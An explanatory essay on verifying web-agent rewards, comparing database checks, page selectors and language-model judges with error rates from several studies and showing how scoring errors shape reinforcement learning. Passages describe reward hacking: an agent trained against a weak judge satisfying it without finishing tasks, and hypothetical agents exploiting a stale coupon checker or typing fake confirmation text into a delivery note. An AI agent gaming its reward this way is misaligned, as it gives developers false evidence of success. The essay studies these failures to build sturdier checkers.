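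Researchers who build their own website can make it record what they want to score. InfiniteWeb, a system that generates websites for training agents, bases its scores on such stored variables. For example, a generated shop could set a variable such as `couponApplied` to true only when its code accepts a coupon. The page could then change without affecting the check, as long as every version of the shop updated the variable correctly.

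*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning* describes VeriEnv, in which a coding agent uses screenshots of a real website to build a copy with a working backend and database. The system then generates tasks and Python programs that check them. Researchers can inspect the copy's database, whereas the real site's is closed to them. But the coding agent has to guess how the real backend works. If a copied shop wrongly accepts two coupons per order, a web agent could earn rewards for behaviour that fails on the real site.

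Checking stored state isn't enough for every task. If a customer asks which kettle is cheapest, a correct run leaves the database unchanged, so the checker has to examine the answer. The short coupon check above would pass an agent that redeemed the coupon but also added a second kettle to the cart. A stricter check would compare the whole database before and after the run and allow only the expected changes, though it would have to ignore harmless changes, such as a new entry in the visitor log.

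### How often checkers and judges are wrong

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with those of human experts. It used 1,302 runs by agents built on four language models, covering 351 tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts looked at the screenshots, actions and reasoning of each run and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Where two people labelled the same run, they agreed 89.3% of the time, so even the expert labels aren't perfectly reliable.

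The benchmarks' own checkers had a precision of 83.8%, meaning that 83.8% of the runs they passed had succeeded. Their recall was only 55.9%, so they failed 44.1% of the runs that had succeeded. The researchers also tested 12 judges, language models that decide from the record of a run whether the agent succeeded. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o and the final accessibility tree, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall.

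These rates determine how far a reported success rate is from the true one. If s is the true rate, P the precision and R the recall, then

`reported rate = s · R / P`

If 30% of runs truly succeeded, the checkers would report a success rate of 20% (0.30 × 0.559 / 0.838). The table shows this calculation for 100 runs, 30 of which truly succeeded.

| | Checkers | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs passed | 16.8 | 24.9 |
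| Failed runs passed | 3.2 | 10.8 |
| Reported success rate | 20% | 36% |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 16% | 30% |

The formula shouldn't be applied to very different success rates. Precision tends to fall on harder tasks, where fewer of the runs that pass are real successes. A rate of 30% is close to the experts' average of about 27% on the three benchmarks that Lù and colleagues report separately.

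If the checkers underestimated every agent by a third, they would at least rank agents correctly. The WebArena results show that they don't. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Agent's model | Experts | Checkers | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 27.6 |

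Both automatic methods rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts score it nine points lower. The percentages imply about 78 tasks per agent, so Qwen2.5-VL led by only three tasks in the checkers' results.

Stale selectors probably had little to do with these errors. In Lù and colleagues' example, the task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answers in a full sentence that it is Acadia National Park, and the checker marks the answer wrong because it accepts only the park's name. The researchers sampled WebArena tasks separately for each type of check, so they could have compared the accuracy of `program_html` checks and answer checks, but they report only overall figures.

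The judges made different mistakes. In one task, a customer wanted the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent stopped after adding it to the cart, but the judge counted the cereal as bought. In another, the agent reported applying a search filter when it hadn't, and the judge accepted the report. Checking the stored orders would have caught the first mistake, and checking the page could have caught the second.

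Judges also had trouble detecting unwanted side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported that an agent had done something unnecessary and possibly harmful, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. Such a judge would be a poor way to check whether an agent had tried the gift-card button before the right one.

### Failed runs that had really succeeded

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled all the runs. Two groups of people then reviewed every run on which the models disagreed and a sample of those on which they agreed.

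The failure verdict was wrong in 23 cases (15.3%). The agent had completed the task in 16 of them. In the other seven, the task was impossible, for example because a search engine blocked the agent with a CAPTCHA.

| Benchmark | What its checker examines | Failures audited | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Answer, web address and page | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | Answer, web address, page and images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
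| WorkArena | Records in ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| OSWorld | Final state of a computer and its programs | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| AssistantBench | Answer | 23 | 0 | 5 |

WebArena wrongly failed 21.7% of its audited runs, while the researchers found no such errors on WorkArena, which checks records. This comparison doesn't show whether checking stored state is more reliable than using selectors, because all five WebArena errors came from matching answers. In one, the checker rejected the agent's correct list of the five posts that recommended a single book. Selectors also had little chance to fail, because the websites hadn't changed.

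A reward that checks stored state can still be wrong. OSWorld's checkers examine the final state of the machine, but they wrongly failed eight of 57 runs (14%) because the agents had reached valid results that the checker's author hadn't foreseen. A shop's coupon check could wrongly fail a run in the same way if it looked for the discount on the order but the shop sometimes recorded it on the individual items.

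The samples are also small. With the method Dong and colleagues use for their overall figure, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 42% for WebArena's rate and 0 to 14% for WorkArena's. Lù and colleagues found that every run WorkArena's checkers passed had succeeded, which is also evidence that its record checks are reliable. The checkers were less accurate on WorkArena++, which has longer tasks on the same platform. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate there was 8.1% according to the checkers and 18.4% according to the experts.

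The audit covers only failures, so it can't show how often the checkers pass a run that should have failed. It also isn't independent of Lù and colleagues' study, because 93 of its runs come from their collection. Its results also depend somewhat on who reviews the runs. On the 104 runs that both groups of reviewers examined, one group considered 20.2% of the failure verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%.

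To measure how often outdated selectors make a checker wrong, researchers could take runs that experts have confirmed as successes, repeat the same actions on a redesigned site, and count how many the old checker marks as failures. They would also need some unsuccessful runs, since a checker with an outdated selector can mark those as successes.

### Scoring agents on other people's websites

An outside developer can't normally query a shop's database. Even if the shop provides an official interface for reading orders, it may not cover everything a task changes, such as a coupon in an unfinished cart. The developer also can't reset the shop between runs or let an agent place hundreds of test orders.

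*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) scores agents on live sites by checking "key nodes", steps that any successful run has to go through. For example, an agent looking for upcoming adventure films on a review site can search in several ways, but it has to reach the page of upcoming films, choose the adventure genre and sort the list. The agent earns a point for each key node and completes the task if it reaches them all.

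Each check looks at the web address, the selector path of the element the agent used, or the value in that element. Pan and colleagues prefer web addresses because redesigns can make selector paths obsolete. For a Yelp search, the check looks in the address for `WiFi.free`, whose presence shows that the agent has applied the free wi-fi filter.

When the address doesn't change, they fall back on the element. A task on the game shop Steam is to add all the extra content for a game to the cart, and the agent has to click exactly this element:

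`//*[@id="dlc_purchase_action"]/div[2]/a/span`

If Steam added another div before the second one, an agent would lose the point even if it pressed the right button. The coupon task would probably need to check a page element too, because applying a coupon often doesn't change the URL.

Pan and colleagues also recorded how quickly their tasks went out of date. They started with 780 tasks from the Mind2Web dataset, about a year after its release, and found that 96 (12%) were no longer possible. They dropped another 142 because the tasks were ambiguous or their key nodes were hard to define, which left 542. Over the next three months, seven of these expired and the recorded steps of 11 more changed. Together these make up 3.3% of the 542 tasks, or about 13% a year if the rate continued.

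These figures measure how long tasks stay usable, which depends only partly on selectors. If a shop stops accepting coupons, the coupon task can't be completed, whichever checker is used. The 11 tasks with changed steps are closer to selector failure, but some of their key nodes may still have worked. Repairing a task took about half as much human effort as first annotating it, partly because software replayed the recorded steps and reported those that no longer worked.

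Checking only the end of a run wouldn't be enough. Only 46 of the 104 tasks in the test set had a final key node that proved the task was complete. For the other 58, the checker also had to check what the agent had done earlier. With a database, the final record might have settled some of those cases.

### Combining a rule with a judge

A judge can score an agent's work on a live website without a locator for each task. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on real sites using a judge and a rule that checks only whether the agent's responses have the right format, including a valid browser command. The judge receives the task, the agent's final answer, recent screenshots and a history of its actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

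A run earns a positive reward if it passes both tests, a negative reward if repeated format errors end it, and zero otherwise. The rule is exact and takes little compute, but it doesn't check coupons, so the judge has to assess everything that matters to the customer.

The reward still uses page elements indirectly. After each action, the software compares the DOM before and after and writes a short message, for instance that a new page has opened or that a field doesn't contain the text the agent typed. The judge receives these messages as part of the history. Their wording applies to any page, so they don't depend on where a particular shop puts its coupon box.

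A typical training run made 43,200 calls to the default judge, GPT-4.1, at a cost of about $545. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a smaller judge to imitate it, using 12,500 agent runs that GPT-4.1 had labelled. On 500 other agent runs, the small judge agreed with GPT-4.1 in 89.8% of cases. Agents trained with either judge did about equally well, averaging 68.3% and 68.4% success on three benchmarks.

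The 89.8% measures how often the small judge agrees with GPT-4.1, so it isn't comparable with the 70% precision limit in Lù and colleagues' study. If GPT-4.1 also mistook adding cereal to the cart for buying it, the small judge would score higher for making the same mistake.

Browserbase, which develops browser-automation software, says in *building verifiers for computer use agents* that a verifier it created with Microsoft Research reduces false positives to about 0%. A verifier could achieve that by rejecting almost every run, so the figure means little without the share of successful runs it accepts.

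Better evidence may help judges as much as better models do. In *RMSWeb*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined successful runs that a judge relying mainly on screenshots had wrongly marked as failures. In about 42% of these, the proof of success was only in the DOM text that the agent had read. In another 37%, the screenshots were sufficient but the judge had overlooked some of them, and in the remaining 21% its reasoning was wrong. They used this analysis to justify scoring their own agent with a different judge, so they had an interest in the result.

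Dong and colleagues found that screenshots matter too. Without them, one of their two judges found only 8 wrongly failed runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. These results support giving a judge both the page's text and screenshots. In Lù and colleagues' test, however, GPT-4o mini was slightly less precise with both than with screenshots alone (62.1% against 64.5%), so a weaker model may not benefit from the added text.

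### What a wrong score does to training

OpenWebRL uses a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent attempts each task several times and learns from the differences between its attempts. If attempt i earns the reward Rᵢ, and the rewards in its group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

`Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ`

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

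None of these studies trained an agent against a checker with a stale selector, so the effect can only be inferred. Suppose an agent attempts the coupon task four times on the redesigned cart, and the original `program_html` check scores each attempt. Three attempts use the coupon box correctly and receive a reward of 0. The fourth types the code into the gift-card field, gets the error message containing "SAVE10" and receives a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of −0.58 and the wrong one has an advantage of 1.73, which would train the agent to use the gift-card field.

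If all four attempts had been correct, they would all have earned 0. OpenWebRL discards groups with identical rewards because they contain no differences to learn from, so the task would have no effect on training. It would also discard the group once the agent had learned to use the gift-card field every time, but then the developer would see a 100% success rate.

Random errors would do less harm. If 30% of runs truly succeed, the rates in AgentRewardBench imply that the checkers pass 56% of successful runs and about 5% of failed ones. The average reward is then 0.51 higher for successful runs than for failed ones, so training would still push the agent in the right direction, but more slowly. For the GPT-4o judge, the difference is 0.68 (83% minus 15%), so it would give a stronger signal than the checkers despite its lower precision.

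The checkers would be better for a simpler kind of training, in which developers keep only the runs that pass and teach a model to imitate them. With the checkers, 16% of the kept runs would be wrong, compared with 30% with the judge. Lù and colleagues therefore treat precision, the share of passing runs that are correct, as the most important measure.

Errors in a reward are unlikely to stay random during training, because the agent repeats whatever earns a reward. Yang and colleagues saw this when they used an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the judge. The agent's training rewards rose higher than with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but its measured success rate was substantially lower. It had apparently learned to satisfy the judge without completing the tasks, a failure known as reward hacking. A selector-based checker would have different loopholes, but the agent could learn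 to exploit those too.

Even accurate partial credit can have mixed effects. Pan and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent feedback on its progress while it worked on 130 tasks. Without feedback, the agent reached 46.9% of the key nodes. This fell to 42.1% with feedback based on GPT-4's judgment alone, and rose to 52.3% when GPT-4 also had human-marked key nodes. But the share of tasks completed was highest without feedback, at 16.9%, and lowest with the marked key nodes, at 12.3%. The feedback was given during runs, not training, and the difference in completed tasks is only six, but a developer who rewards key nodes should also check how many tasks the agent finishes.

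A reward model trained on a checker's labels could spread the checker's errors to other sites. If a stale selector had labelled hundreds of successful coupon runs as failures, the model might learn to penalise agents in other shops when a "coupon applied" message appears. If most of the other labels were right, the model could instead learn that the message means success, because it would have seen many more shops where that was true. This too is inference, but it suggests looking for stale checkers by examining the runs where a reward model and a checker disagree.

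Developers can also reward single actions by comparing them with recorded ones. Liu and colleagues trained their agent this way on saved pages, so the elements couldn't change between recording and training. They warn against scoring actions by text similarity. `click e12` and `click e16` are 89% similar by edit distance, but in the earlier example one presses the gift-card button and the other presses the coupon button.

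Their reward therefore has four levels: 1 for an exact match, 0.7 for an action that is right in essentials, 0.3 for the right kind of action with a wrong detail (such as the wrong element), and 0 for anything else. With it, their smaller agent's success rate on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark rose from 59.4% to 66.4%. So a reward tied to page elements can be useful when the page is fixed. But as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it can't credit a valid solution that differs from the recording. For example, an agent that submitted the coupon by pressing Enter might get a reward of 0.

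### A checker that uses role, proximity and text

If the page is the only evidence, a checker could use role, proximity and text to find the element to inspect. For the coupon, it might look for a status message near the words "Coupon code" that says the shop has applied a discount. This check would still work after the gift-card redesign and, if it compared meanings, after a change of wording from "applied" to "accepted".

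The same tolerance makes false passes more likely. After an agent enters a valid gift card, a message saying "Applied" might appear between the two boxes, close enough to "Coupon code" to count as a pass. An agent could also write the evidence itself. If it enters "Coupon code SAVE10 applied" in the cart's delivery notes field and the shop displays the note on the page, a search by text and proximity may find it, whereas a selector for the coupon box would ignore it. The agent might write such a note once by chance, without intending to deceive anyone, and a reward would make it do so more often.

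Looking for something the shop calculates is safer than excluding everything the agent typed, which would also exclude the shop's real confirmation because it contains "SAVE10". If the kettle costs $40 and the coupon takes off 10%, the checker can look for a total of $36 as well as the confirmation. The total alone wouldn't be enough, because a $4 gift card would also bring it to $36.

The checker could also open the cart in a new browser session, logged in as the same customer. Text that the agent typed but never submitted would be gone, but the page would still show what the shop had saved, such as a delivery note. This is often as close as an outsider can get to reading the database.

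A checker also needs a way to report that a result is inconclusive. In the `program_html` example, a selector that matched nothing might produce a score of 0, as if the agent had failed. ServiceNow's evaluator has a separate error status for problems in the evaluation itself. A checker that uses several signals could return this status when no element reaches the minimum score or when two elements score almost the same. Developers should then exclude the run from training and report the number of excluded runs, since a high number would suggest that the site has changed.

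Dong and colleagues recommend testing checkers on both correct and incorrect results. For the coupon, a developer could keep one script that redeems the code correctly and another that enters it in the wrong field, and run both after every redesign. The stale `program_html` check would reject the first result and accept the second, so the developer would discover the problem before using the check to train an agent. On a live shop, the scripts might also break, but the developer would then at least know that the page had changed.
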